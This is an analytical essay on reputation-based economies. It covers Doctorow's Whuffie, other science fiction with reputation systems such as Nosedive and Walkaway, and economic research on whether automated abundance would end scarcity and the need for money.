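Debra is the most skilful of them. In Beijing, while evicting squatters who wanted to tear the park down, she sent Tim to give their children piggyback rides so that the group would not lose Whuffie. In Florida she invites influential members of other ad-hocs to an early preview of the new Hall, because their approval will protect the project while she finishes it. After Julius's vandalism, she tells his ad-hoc that she does not hold them responsible, and they applaud her. Within a couple of weeks, millions of guests esteem her group for its struggle against jealousy and sabotage.

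Julius does the same with less talent. When his ad-hoc agrees to renovate the Mansion, he has scaffolding put up round the front, although no real work will happen there. He recruits devoted fans of the ride to stand on it in costume, trowelling on fake cement and scraping it off again. One of them, a 19-year-old called Kim, records everything for her followers, and her Whuffie rises. The scheme works until Debra praises Kim's ideas and offers to find places for her friends. The fans then invite Debra to redesign the Mansion.

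Dan's case is worse. He arrives in Florida wanting to die but unable to go through with it. Lil tells him he has left it too late, because killing himself with a score as low as his would make him look like a failure. She advises him to find productive work, rebuild his Whuffie and then die with dignity. Dan takes the advice, and his score begins to rise. Julius traces part of the increase to his own murder, when Debra's people admired how calmly Dan had moved the body out of the guests' sight.

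At the end of the novel, Dan confesses that he arranged the murder in a deal with Debra meant to restore his reputation. The admiration for his calmness therefore looks like part of what he gained from the deal.

In the 2010 interview, Doctorow said that people respond badly to anything that somebody measures. Google counted links because a link was a sign that someone liked a page, but once people knew this, they made links just to be counted. If Google explains its method, people cheat, and if it keeps the method secret, nobody has much reason to trust the results. Doctorow admitted that he avoided this problem in the novel by imagining a machine that always knows what a person feels and what the feeling is about, which he thought even Supreme Court judges could not do.

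Even this perfect machine does not prevent cheating in the story. Dan's admirers were sincere, and the implants recorded their feelings correctly, but some of them did not know what he had done. Reading minds more accurately would not help, because the score can only be as accurate as the opinions it is based on.

### The case for Whuffie

In the prologue, Julius gets his friend Dan to concede that Whuffie has "recaptured the true essence of money". In the old days, Julius says, a person who was broke but respected would not starve, while a person who was rich but hated could not buy security or peace. He argues that money only roughly measured a person's "personal capital" with friends and neighbours. Whuffie measures that capital directly, so it is a better guide to how well somebody is doing.

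Doctorow made much the same case in his own voice on the WELL, where he called money "just a crude way of measuring esteem". He added that a Whuffie economy would have no rich jerks, because a person would be poor in the eyes of anyone who considered them a jerk.

Julius's argument is historically doubtful. Respected people have starved in famines, and many hated people have lived long lives behind high walls. His argument is more persuasive about a village, where neighbours would feed a good man who had fallen on hard times. But money is useful partly because it lets people trade without knowing or liking each other.

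The claim about jerks fails when people compete for a single thing. Julius thinks Debra is a ruthless fraud, and his own score for her can be as low as he likes. But there is only one Hall of Presidents, and the steering committee, the guests and the other ad-hocs think she is wonderful. A personal score helps people decide whom to trust, where to eat or what to read, because each of them can choose differently. When many people want something there is only one of, one opinion has to win, and it will usually be the majority's.

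### The doubts of 2003

Doctorow was already criticizing Whuffie in the month the novel came out, although readers have sometimes taken it as a proposal and his later attacks on it can look like a change of heart.

On 29 January 2003, Stross asked Doctorow on the WELL about inflation and crashes in reputation. Doctorow thought inflation unlikely and worried more about what he called lock-in, where the most popular sources get the most opportunities to become more popular. "Incumbency is probably the biggest problem a reputation system has", he wrote, and added that it was probably the biggest problem everywhere else too, since the rich also get richer.

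Stross then asked how the system would cope with charming, manipulative sociopaths, whom he had seen rise to the top of companies. Doctorow guessed that most people could see through them, citing office workers who loathe their managers and the distrust of slick executives after the energy company Enron collapsed. But he conceded that reputation economies might be vulnerable to them.

Ari Davidow, another participant, objected that people earn reputation inside groups that cannot judge one another. The executives whom engineers despise are highly regarded by other executives, and Davidow observed that Hitler had enormous Whuffie with the German public. In the same discussion, Doctorow (2003) agreed that a large total of acclaim is weak evidence that somebody deserves it.

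Doctorow then explained the novel's meetings, which Davidow had found wooden. He had written them to reflect his prediction that a mature reputation economy would put people under pressure not to offend anyone. He thought people in volunteer organizations already felt this pressure.

The pressure to get along runs through the novel. When Debra takes the Hall of Presidents from Lil, Lil smiles and cooperates because complaining would make her look childish. The members of Lil's ad-hoc never argue if they can help it. Suneep, who builds the rides, says he could rebuild the Mansion in about eight weeks, but that it would normally take five years because everyone has to have a say at every stage. When the ad-hoc finally resists and carries Debra's equipment out of the Mansion, some members are so ashamed of causing a scene that they slip away partway through.

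In September 2003 a guest writer on a fan site called the Whuffie blog argued that people in a reputation economy could become outcasts through no fault of their own, with no objective facts to protect them. Doctorow called this a good point on his website and wrote that Whuffie lacked the basic safeguards of a democracy, such as protection for minority opinions. He thought this was less serious in the novel, because it is hard to oppress people who have everything they need, but he called the social effect of the pressure to conform "ultimately highly corrosive".

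Julius's story supports this, though not through the loss of his car. He loses the car because he has wrecked other people's work, which most societies would punish, and not because he holds an unpopular opinion about theme parks. But he is telling the truth about his murder, and when he repeats his accusation to a room full of colleagues, they believe Debra because he is the least respected person there. Nobody has banned him from speaking or disproved what he says, but his low score is enough to make people stop listening. This is a strong example of the danger Doctorow described, and he invented it before he wrote the post.

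Doctorow kept to this view in later interviews. Gizmodo's *Cory Doctorow To Fans* quotes him from *The Guardian* calling himself "a deep Whuffie sceptic" because Whuffie has the faults of a cash economy, including low social mobility and prizes that go to a few winners. He also calls it "punishing of minority viewpoints", and thinks a society that does not protect unpopular ideas is probably doomed.

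### The argument of 2016

In *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies*, a March 2016 essay in the science fiction magazine *Locus*, Doctorow admitted that Whuffie "would make a terrible currency". The essay collects his earlier complaints and adds new ones.

According to Doctorow, esteem collects around people who already have it. A person with a good reputation gets invitations to lead projects, give speeches and open buildings. These improve the reputation further and let the person take credit for successes and blame failures on others. Doctorow says money works in the same way. A rich man who gives a couple of million to charity without noticing the difference becomes a public hero, while a poor woman who makes a real sacrifice to take in a foster child gets hardly any recognition.

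Debra's career in the novel follows this course. A successful ride at one Disney park gets her the Pirates of the Caribbean, and success there helps her win the Hall of Presidents. By the time she reaches the Mansion, Dan says her group can do almost anything and get away with it. Suneep worries about credit as the essay describes, expecting another team to finish his work and collect the esteem for it.

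In the novel, however, people at the top of the Bitchun Society can lose their position quickly. Lil's parents once helped seize the whole park from its shareholders, and Debra takes the Hall from an ad-hoc that had run it for years. Getting in from the bottom is much harder. Hopeful newcomers arrive in Orlando every year, and Julius won a place in the ad-hoc only because Lil took him to parties and passed his thesis round among her friends.

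In 2003 Doctorow guessed that people would see through sociopaths, but in the later essay he says that Whuffie collects around "sociopathic jerks" who get ahead by charming or frightening others. He offers no new evidence about sociopaths, but he does mention real systems in support of his case, including eBay's seller ratings, an app called Peeple for rating people, and China's citizen scores.

Lil defends Debra's victory by saying that the whole point of a meritocracy is that the best things survive. Doctorow answers that nobody has an objective measure of merit, so nobody can know whether a society is rewarding it. If success is the only evidence of merit, the claim that merit brings success is circular. He attributes success to some mixture of skill, persistence and luck, and says the greatest luck is to be born into a family that feeds, loves and educates its children. Billions of people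 lack some of that luck, and there must be many potential Stephen Hawkings among them.

He overstates this a little, because people can measure some kinds of merit quite well once they agree on what they want. Julius can prove he is good at moving crowds, since he raised the Mansion's capacity from 2,365 to 2,600 guests an hour by speeding up part of the ride. But Tim's new design deliberately lets fewer people through and gives each of them a more intense experience. Measuring capacity can't settle which version is better, because Julius and Tim disagree about what the ride is for. Whuffie settles it by counting admirers, and Julius has fewer than Tim.

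Doctorow also thinks reputation can be worse than money, because famous businesspeople can go bankrupt, ruin their investors and then raise another fortune to gamble with. A reader commenting under the essay found this odd, since a reputation system is supposed to prevent that. The objection is reasonable. Doctorow's example shows that fame can sway investors, but it comes from an economy that runs on money. A working Whuffie score would at least have recorded how the ruined investors felt.

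Finally, Doctorow tests reputation against the three functions of money, using vintage *Star Wars* figures and anti-fungal cream as examples, and finds it "pretty much useless" for all of them. He does not go into detail, but the novel illustrates the problem. Nobody in the Bitchun Society says how much Whuffie a dinner costs, and a dinner could hardly have one price if every diner's score depends on who is looking. Dan can take Julius out to restaurants but cannot transfer his own reputation to him.

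Julius might answer that Whuffie does not need to do any of this where food, shelter and medicine are free, and that a score may still be a tolerable way to hand out restaurant tables. But Dan's story shows what it is like to depend on esteem over a long life. After his last mission, he spent eight years in Istanbul writing papers about the communities he had converted. As far as Julius can tell, Dan offended no one there, but people lost interest in him, and a score that had been too long to fit on the screen fell almost to zero. He never went hungry, but he could not save up admiration for the years when nobody was thinking about him.

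## Which other stories run a society on reputation, and how do they turn out?

Doctorow's Bitchun Society has both a reputation score and machines that make nearly everything. Other writers separate the two. Some imagine communities where people live by one another's good opinion without counting it, and others imagine scores in places short of work, safety or housing. The stories with the most abundance mostly don't have the strongest reputation systems, which suggests that abundance alone isn't enough to turn a society towards reputation. The writers also disagree about whether living by reputation is a good idea.

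### Debts that nobody writes down

Eric Frank Russell's comic story "...And Then There Were None" (Astounding Science Fiction, June 1951) takes place on a planet without money, police or officials. A battleship from Earth brings an ambassador who means to annex the planet, but his men can't find anyone in charge. The inhabitants call themselves Gands, after Gandhi, and answer orders with "I won't."

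The Gands trade in obligations, or "obs". A person who does a favour plants an ob on whoever receives it, and the receiver kills the ob by doing something in return. Firefighters race to a burning brewery because a brewery can repay them well. Shops supply the fire squad with goods in advance so that a fire won't leave the shops deep in debt.

Gands can also pass obs on. Suppose a tinsmith makes milk churns for a farmer but already has all the food he wants. If the tinsmith owes his tailor something, the farmer can feed the tailor, and both debts are settled. An ob passed on like this is close to money, as are the favours concertgoers promise each other in Banks's *Look to Windward*. But the Gands won't write obs down. Jeff Baines, who runs a food shop, tells two visitors that people who need a printed record of every debt can't trust each other.

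The system works because people can judge from reputation who is likely to repay. Gand children learn the story of Idle Jack, who took whatever he liked and gave nothing back. Within a few months his whole town knew, and everyone refused to serve him. He moved from town to town, but the towns were small and people visited one another, so the news reached each new place faster. He lasted two weeks in the twenty-fifth town, eight days in the twenty-sixth and one day in the twenty-seventh, and walkers later found him hanging from a tree.

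The ambassador thinks that the system "manages to function only because of large surpluses" and would collapse if overpopulation caused shortages. Russell makes him a pompous fool, and the ship's captain answers that the system works. The ambassador is probably right about land, though, because a Gand gets a farm by using an empty one, and that rule works only while there are empty farms. The rest of the system depends on people lacking things, so full automation would damage this economy more than a bad harvest would. Gands plough, cook and mend roofs for one another, and if machines did all of it, nobody would owe anybody a favour.

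Russell plainly sides with the Gands. Of the 420 men who go on the first shore leave, only 200 come back, and the ship eventually leaves to avoid losing the rest.

### Esteem among people who have everything

In James P. Hogan's *Voyage from Yesteryear* (1982), scientists launch a probe carrying human genetic data shortly before a world war. It reaches a planet called Chiron, where robots raise the first children. With fusion power and unlimited robot labour, the Chironians have no use for money. They respect one another for what each does well, and nobody keeps a tally. A ship from Earth then arrives to impose a government, but most of its passengers end up joining the colony.

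Reviewers have read the colony's politics in opposite ways. Grossberg, in *Authoritarian imperialism vs. free-market anarchy in an interstellar future*, praises it as a "radically free libertarian society", and the Libertarian Futurist Society gave the book its annual prize in 1983. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod admired it as a communist anarchy. MacLeod's label seems to fit better, since it is hard to have a free market where nothing has a price.

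Hogan credited upbringing as well as abundance. The book grew out of a friend's question about the conflict in Northern Ireland, to which the only solution he could see was to separate the children from the adults before they learned their parents' hatreds. The Chironians behave well partly because nobody taught them to behave badly. Noggle argues in *Book Report* that the generations that grew up in the rich West since 1982 refute this, because they turned out "quite petty". That isn't much of a test, because those children had ordinary parents and most expected to need a job. A proper test would require robots to raise a generation from birth, which nobody could do.

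Chiron is also small. In the sample chapter Baen published, most of the population still lives in or around a single town 49 years after its founding. People there can see for themselves who is good at what. Respect does not settle everything there, though. When a military faction from the ship threatens the colony with its weapons, the Chironians destroy the faction with a beam of antimatter.

The Dwellers in Banks's *The Algebraist* (2004) live for millions of years on gas giant planets and value kudos above all. According to the passages that Economic Science Fiction reproduces, any Dweller can get mass-produced goods, even spaceships, from "Common" as a right. Kudos gets a Dweller something better than Common, such as a fashionable tailor. The tailor doesn't need to work, but takes clients to raise his own kudos, which grows with the power of the people he dresses. One client, a City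 Administrator, gains in turn by mentioning him in the right conversations.

*Economic Science Fiction* calls kudos a "reputation currency", which is misleading because nobody in this example hands any over, and the tailor and his client both end up with more. Majid, in *Iain M. Banks*, more accurately takes the book to show that kudos remains a powerful motive in a society beyond scarcity. But a motive is not a method of allocation, and the Dwellers fill posts such as City Administrator by lottery, rota or vote rather than by kudos. Banks plays all this for comedy and neither recommends nor condemns it.

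### Scores for hard times

Most of the stories with a score begin in worse circumstances. In Bruce Sterling's *Distraction* (1998), set in the 2040s, the American economy has half collapsed. FoAM's reading notes, *Distraction*, quote a passage in which more than half of Americans have given up formal employment because there are so few jobs. Many become nomads who live on cheap technology and, according to a review on P2P Foundation's *Distraction* page, store reputation as a currency on "reputation servers". They do this out of need rather than abundance. *Permanent Crisis and Technosociality in Bruce Sterling's Distraction* quotes a character who observes that "organization is the only thing they've got".

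This is close to what the 1964 committee on cybernation feared. The nomads need to know which strangers will keep their word, because they have no employers to vouch for anyone. They also belong to two rival groups, the Moderators and the Regulators, and a good reputation in one is unlikely to help much in the other. Near Future Laboratory's *Dog Eared "Distraction"* interprets the book as a picture of a world network that has split along the same line.

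Sterling has some sympathy for the nomads, but he later wrote a short story told from the other side, published on Shareable, a website that promotes sharing. The narrator, an ex-convict with a very bad trust rating, can't get help with his business until he writes an advertisement explaining himself.

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) opens in an economy that still uses money. Manfred Macx invents things, gives the ideas away and lives on gifts from grateful people who profit from them. One group pays his hotel bill and a band covers his public transport. The American tax authorities want a share. One evening Manfred notices that his reputation has risen two per cent for no obvious reason, along with every other publicly traded reputation. Stross had asked Doctorow in 2003 about inflation and crashes in reputation, and here he shows how they could happen. Once people can speculate on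 a reputation, its price can move without anyone's conduct changing.

The reputation economy doesn't last in *Accelerando*, either. As machines become more intelligent, they develop a system of trade called Economics 2.0, which unmodified humans can't understand well enough to join. Macx can live as he does only during the brief period when human ideas are still valuable.

In Scott Westerfeld's *Extras* (2007), a Japanese city adopts a reputation system only after abundance ends. For generations the cities gave people whatever they asked for and kept them docile with a brain-damaging operation at sixteen. Once the citizens recover, they want far more, and the city has to ration. It awards merits for useful work and also ranks everyone by fame, which rises when other people talk about them. Aya Fuse, a fifteen-year-old ranked somewhere beyond 450,000th, becomes a celebrity by broadcasting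 that she has discovered a weapon for destroying cities. She is wrong about what the machine is for, but Westerfeld treats her sympathetically and criticizes the ranking, which rewards attention whether or not the story is true.

*Eclipse Phase* (2009), a tabletop role-playing game, has rules for reputation. It is set ten years after hostile artificial intelligences wrecked Earth and left the survivors scattered across the solar system. Each character has a separate reputation score on each of several networks, including those for anarchists, scientists and criminals. To get a favour, the player rolls dice against the relevant score, and larger favours are harder to get. A character who asks for too much too soon can "burn" reputation, which lowers the score until good conduct raises it again.

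Having several networks partly answers Ari Davidow's objection to Whuffie, that groups can't judge one another's members. An anarchist's good name means little to a Martian corporation, and the rules reflect this. The setting also compares societies with similar technology. People throughout the solar system have machines that can make almost anything, but the corporations of the inner planets restrict what the machines may produce and still use money. In many outer settlements anybody can use the machines, and people rely on reputation for favours. This is the clearest fictional support for Doctorow's premise, although the comparison isn't fully controlled, because many of the outer settlements also have no government.

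"Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, is set in a society without abundance. People rate each other from one to five stars after each encounter, and eye implants display everyone's average. Lacie Pound, who has about 4.2, wants a flat in an expensive development that gives a discount to anyone with 4.5. She would still have to pay rent, so the score supplements money. To reach 4.5, she accepts an invitation to give a speech at a popular old friend's wedding. A cancelled flight, an outburst at the check-in desk and further bad luck then ruin her average. Her low score makes each new problem harder to solve, much as it does for Julius.

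A lorry driver who gives Lacie a lift says she stopped caring about her own rating when her husband had cancer and the hospital gave his bed to a patient rated 4.4 because he was rated 4.3. The characters smile constantly because ratings depend on what people enter on their phones, whether or not they mean it, whereas Julius's reputation fell only when his neighbours actually disliked him. The writers clearly disapprove of the rating system, and the episode ends with Lacie in a cell, happily exchanging insults with another prisoner.

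### The tavern in *Walkaway*

Fourteen years after his first novel, Doctorow returned to the subject in *Walkaway* (Doctorow, 2017). The rich have taken nearly everything, and people with no place in their world, which they call "default", move to abandoned land. They live fairly well there, using free designs and machines that print food, clothes and building parts. *Digital Humanity* (Bussière, 2018) cites an essay in which Doctorow treats abundance almost as a formula, with what people have divided by what they want and multiplied by how well they distribute it. Default has enough machines but distributes goods poorly.

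The walkaways are proudest of the Belt and Braces, a tavern that serves free meals to a couple of hundred people on an ordinary day and about five hundred on a Sunday. Drones find scrap in the surrounding ruins, software works out how to build with it, and coloured light marks anything that needs attention. Nobody gives orders, and anyone who wants to work just starts. Even asking for a job is bad manners, because it treats the other person as the boss.

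The software began as a United Nations project for refugee shelters. Its first versions had leaderboards for the builders who installed the most parts correctly or scavenged the best materials. Builders got into fistfights, and the losers left to put up smaller buildings of their own, so a site might have the first three storeys of a planned ten and several ever smaller rival buildings. Later versions reported a crooked beam without naming who had put it there. That person could then help fix it without losing face, and the builders got on much better. Doctorow invented both the experiments and their results.

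Limpopo, one of the tavern's founders, has contributed about ten times as much to its software as anyone else. She knows this because she keeps count, which is against her principles, since a gift made in hope of reward is "an investment, not a gift". But she finds the tally satisfying and can't stop. On a busy Sunday she hurries from one red light to the next and hopes her friends won't notice how much she is doing.

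Other walkaways want to make the counting official, with a system of "reputation capital" in which people get out what they put in. Limpopo would benefit most, since according to the passages Bussière quotes, she could stay "for years without lifting a finger". The practical argument against the plan is that people would work absurd hours to beat one another and fiddle the statistics, and the tavern would end up with unhappy people doing poor work. When the plan's supporters take over the Belt and Braces anyway, Limpopo and her friends leave without a fight and build another tavern.

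Bussière concludes that Doctorow "decisively stages the superiority of the gift economy over the reputation economy". Doctorow certainly prefers the gift economy, and the argument agrees with what he had written about reputation the year before. But "decisively" goes too far, because the novel's gift economy contains a reputation system. Walkaways who take the best things or spoil them through carelessness get no party invitations, and nobody looks out for them. "Even without a ledger, there was still a ledger," Limpopo reflects, and she works so hard partly to store up goodwill in case she needs it.

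The unwritten ledger also affects who gets to work. On a Sunday there is "always competition for the best jobs", and the first person through the door gets to greet the guests. Newcomers may eat as much as they like, but Limpopo privately thinks they haven't yet earned the right to help, something people from miles around would boast of having done. Chances to be useful are scarce at the Belt and Braces, where food is free. Bussière writes that walkaways consider everyone valuable whatever they contribute, which is true of how they share meals and beds but not jobs.

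Still, an unwritten reputation affects people at the bottom differently than a score does. A freeloader at the Belt and Braces still gets dinner because no machine checks his number at the door, and nobody can climb by manipulating the figures. But he can't look up what people hold against him, which was also Shevek's trouble on Anarres. Doctorow doesn't address this problem, perhaps because his main witness is Limpopo, whom everyone admires.

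The gift economy works because people can easily leave. A newcomer asks Limpopo what would happen if a gang of trolls seized the tavern, posted armed guards and charged admission. She replies that her friends would "build another Belt and Braces down the road", which they could do because the design is free and the ruins are full of materials. Julius couldn't do this because there was only one Haunted Mansion, and neither could Shevek, who had no second printing press. Here, abundance makes reputation matter less and gives whoever controls the tavern little power over others, however the enthusiasts keep score.

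However, the founders give up a building they love when they leave, along with fifty fuel cells that they salvaged from abandoned jets and may not find again. Limpopo also admits that some people will set their hearts on a particular spot that many others want, and that there may never be enough for them. Her method doesn't work for the harbour flat, which nobody can rebuild elsewhere.

### Where the scores are

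Set side by side, the stories don't suggest that abundance leads to a score:

| Story | Is there a number? | Is the society abundant? | Does the author approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "...And Then There Were None" (1951) | No | Spare food and land, but people work | Yes |
| *Voyage from Yesteryear* (1982) | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Distraction* (1998) | Yes | No | Partly |
| *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003) | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
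| *The Algebraist* (2004) | No | Yes | Amused |
| *Accelerando* (2005) | Yes | Not at first | Partly |
| *Extras* (2007) | Yes | Formerly | Mostly not |
| *Eclipse Phase* (2009) | Yes, several | In many outer settlements | Mostly |
| "Nosedive" (2016) | Yes | No | No |
| *Walkaway* (2017) | Not until the takeover | At the tavern | Prefers gifts |

The most comfortable societies tend not to use a reputation score. That makes sense, because people who can get dinner, a house and a spaceship just by asking seldom need to check whether a stranger will repay a debt. Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* and *Eclipse Phase* are exceptions.

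The lack of a government explains more of these cases than abundance does. The Gands, the Chironians, Sterling's nomads, many of the outer settlements and the walkaways have no courts to make people keep their promises, so they depend on knowing who has kept them before. Some of these groups are rich in goods and others are very poor. The city in *Extras* is an exception, since it has an effective government and uses its fame ranking to ration.

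Abundance makes a great difference to people nobody likes. Idle Jack starved, and the lorry driver's husband lost his hospital bed to a patient rated a tenth of a star higher. A Dweller everyone despises can still get a free spaceship and leave.

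## Would automated abundance end the need for money?

In Doctorow's premise, money disappears because machines make nearly everything and everyone can have what the machines produce. Since 2025, several economists have worked out what might happen if AI could do every kind of work, and their results can be used to test that reasoning.

### What machines cannot multiply

In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek prefers the term "material abundance" to "post-scarcity", because economists call a thing scarce whenever its price is above zero, and he expects even very cheap things to keep a price. He imagines telling people in 1800 that their descendants would be twenty times richer, which they would have found unbelievable. By their standards, rich countries today are already close to post-scarcity, but few people there feel that way because they still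 have to pay for things out of limited incomes.

Korinek argues more broadly that the most valuable thing in an economy is whatever limits production. Before the Industrial Revolution that was land, which made the lords who controlled it powerful. Machines then made land less of a limit, and wages rose because workers were now scarce. If machines can do the workers' jobs as well, the next limit may be energy or certain rare earths, though Korinek says he doesn't know which it will be.

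Even if land becomes more valuable again, some of it will matter much more than the rest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach and ignore the million or so family houses around Kansas City. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of that price is for the building or for being near other people. Robots could put up buildings anywhere, but they couldn't make another beach in the same place.

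But a fixed supply is not enough to make something expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, compares two economies in which nobody can add computer hardware. In one, technology keeps increasing what the same machines can produce while demand stays the same, so the rent their owners can charge falls almost to zero. In the other, the hardware has a fixed limit on traffic and users want more than it can handle, so the rent lasts. A popular lakeshore is like the second case, because better software can't make room for more houses along it.

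Human attention is scarce in a different way, since it matters only if people want it from a human. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects in *What will be scarce?* that they will. He uses the term "relational sector" for work in which the customer is partly paying for the person, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. His opening example is Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more machines, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI-made print by 21 per cent.

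The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is less sure that people will insist on a human. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he imagines an AI system that uses vast computing power to diagnose and treat illness, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from it because it lacked the human touch. Most would not. But a parent who wants the best treatment may still want a human nurse to sit with the child, so Imas and Restrepo could both be right about different parts of the child's care.

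Positional goods, such as first place in a race, would stay scarce however people came to view machines, because their value depends on others having less of them.

### Machine goods and lakeside plots

How much these scarce things would matter depends on how people divide their spending between them and everything else. Suppose an economy sells only machine-made goods and a fixed number of lakeside plots. People initially spend half their money on each. Then machine output rises a hundredfold.

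The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people accept more of one thing in place of the other. It is the percentage by which the ratio of goods to plots that people choose goes up when plots become one per cent dearer relative to goods. Economists often treat this number as constant. If σ stands for the elasticity, M for the quantity of machine goods and L for the quantity of plots, a common formula for people's satisfaction U is:

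U = (M^r + L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

(At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use the square root of M × L instead.) Setting both quantities to 1 at the start makes people spend equally on each. Buyers go on swapping one thing for the other until the price of a plot, counted in machine goods, equals (M/L)^(1/σ). Since L stays at 1, the rest is arithmetic:

Share of spending on plots = 1 ÷ (1 + M^((σ − 1)/σ))

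With M = 100 and an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1. Since 100^(−1) is 0.01, the share is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 99 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for two other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Rise in the price of a plot, counted in machine goods | Share of spending on plots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 99% |
| 1 | 100 times | 50% |
| 2 | 10 times | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machine goods and lakeside plots is 0.5, people soon have enough machine goods and spend nearly all their money outbidding one another for the plots. If it is 2, extra machine goods, perhaps including a convincing artificial lake, substitute fairly well for living there. A plot still costs ten times as many goods as before, but people have a hundred times as many goods to offer, so plots take up a smaller share of their budgets.

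People use money in all three cases but spend it in different places. With the low elasticity, everything in the shops together costs one per cent of what people spend, which is close to what most people mean by post-scarcity, and the lake is at its most expensive. With the high elasticity, the lake is easier to afford, but people spend 91 per cent of their money in the shops because they keep wanting more of what the machines make.

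Song finds the same three cases in a more detailed model, where people own different amounts of land and other resources. There, automation raises the price of the fixed good only if people devote fewer total resources to the automated good. If they respond to low prices by buying far more, the automated sector uses at least as many resources as before, and none are freed to push up the price of land. Song therefore defines abundance by total spending, so a good is abundant when all that people want of it takes up almost none of the economy's resources, whatever its unit price.

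### Which case is realistic?

Economists don't have a good measurement of the relevant elasticity. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Imas said that they lack data on how consumer demand responds to prices in general, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it. The evidence from particular goods is mixed.

Food behaves like the machine goods in the low case. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because people who can easily afford food soon have enough of it. Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has also fallen, although the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold. When coal became cheaper in Britain about two centuries ago, by contrast, people used so much more of it that they spent more on it in total. Patel adds that renting an H100, a chip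 widely used for AI, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out, because AI had created new uses for computing power.

The money that people saved on machine-made goods has not poured into land, as it should have by now if all those goods behaved like food. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 per cent, far below its level in the distant past. Part of the reason is that better farming gets more food from each field, which the lakeside example leaves out.

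Trammell's explanation is that people keep inventing new things to buy. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that, with automation, people would soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People got far richer, but they spent the money on things that no Mongolian of the time had heard of, and the share of spending that goes to singers is still tiny. So each machine-made good may have a low elasticity while machine-made goods as a whole have a high one, as long as people keep inventing new kinds.

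This makes the 99 per cent case look unlikely for some time, and an elasticity of one or more seems the better guess. But that guess is based on a period when inventors could always find something new that people wanted. Trammell and Patel themselves expect the share going to natural resources to rise to 100 per cent in the very long run, when solar panels and robot factories have filled the world.

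The formula also wrongly assumes that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. Imas relies on a study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes more than three quarters of the historical movement of spending between farming, manufacturing and services to people becoming richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices. People a hundred times richer might therefore care much more about the lake, or about having a human waiter, than the example allows.

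Trammell replied in a comment under the essay that Imas was treating two kinds of enrichment as one. A person who gets a larger budget for existing goods may well spend more of it on human service, as the rich do today, but a society that gets richer through technology also gets new goods. Trammell's view seems the better reading of the past. But Imas's claim in the essay was narrower. He accepted that the share of income paid to workers might fall, but thought that human service would still make up a substantial part of the economy.

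### Who owns the machines

In the lakeside economy, the owners of the plots collect 99 per cent of all income at an elasticity of 0.5, and the owners of the machines collect 91 per cent at an elasticity of 2. Anyone who owns neither gets no income, no matter how cheap the goods are. Most people today get by because they can also sell their labour.

Restrepo asks what would happen to wages. He separates bottleneck work, which an economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing food and energy would probably be bottleneck work, while literature and hospitality might be supplementary. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power is still limited and a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. But nobody will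 pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

If replacing a bookkeeper takes $50,000 worth of computing power a year, the bookkeeper can earn at most $50,000, and that limit doesn't rise even if the economy grows a thousandfold. If the world has just enough computing power to replace every worker, wages make up at most half of all income. If it has 99 times as much, they make up at most 1 percent. Restrepo expects nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of computers.

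He also argues that workers as a group would earn no less than before, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. Restrepo acknowledges that this holds only if the zone doesn't need land or energy that the AI economy also wants. He answers that AI would help to expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and the returns to land together would still rise, and people own land just as they own their labour. But that would do little for people who own no land, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, according to Trammell and Patel.

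Other economists think people will stay necessary. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that workers would keep a constant share of income if machines never learned to do one essential physical task. The proof assumes an elasticity of one between physical and mental work, the middle case of the lakeside example. With a lower elasticity, physical workers would end up with nearly all the income, as the plot owners do, and with a higher one they would end up with very little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that the bottleneck is human checking, because unchecked AI work can look valuable while doing damage. Either kind of work could support wages as long as machines were bad at it, but Restrepo's result assumes that machines eventually become good at everything.

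The change might also come suddenly, after years of rising wages. In a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as machines take over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining ones. Wages plummet after machines have taken over about 80 per cent of tasks.

Ownership matters more once wages make up less of people's income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the share of income that goes to computers, robots and other physical capital to approach 100 per cent. They point out that everyone has one brain, which limits how unequal wages can be, while a person can accumulate any number of machines and leave them to their children.

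Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient in the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. They think that if all income came from capital, the coefficient for income could settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

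Access to the lake also depends on who owns what. In Song's model, a person's share of the scarce good is an average of their share of the economy's other purchasing power and their share of the scarce asset itself. If the two count equally, somebody with one per cent of the purchasing power and three per cent of the plots gets the use of two per cent of the plots. Dividing the land equally can therefore make access to it less equal when the people with the least land have the most money, because the two inequalities had been offsetting each other.

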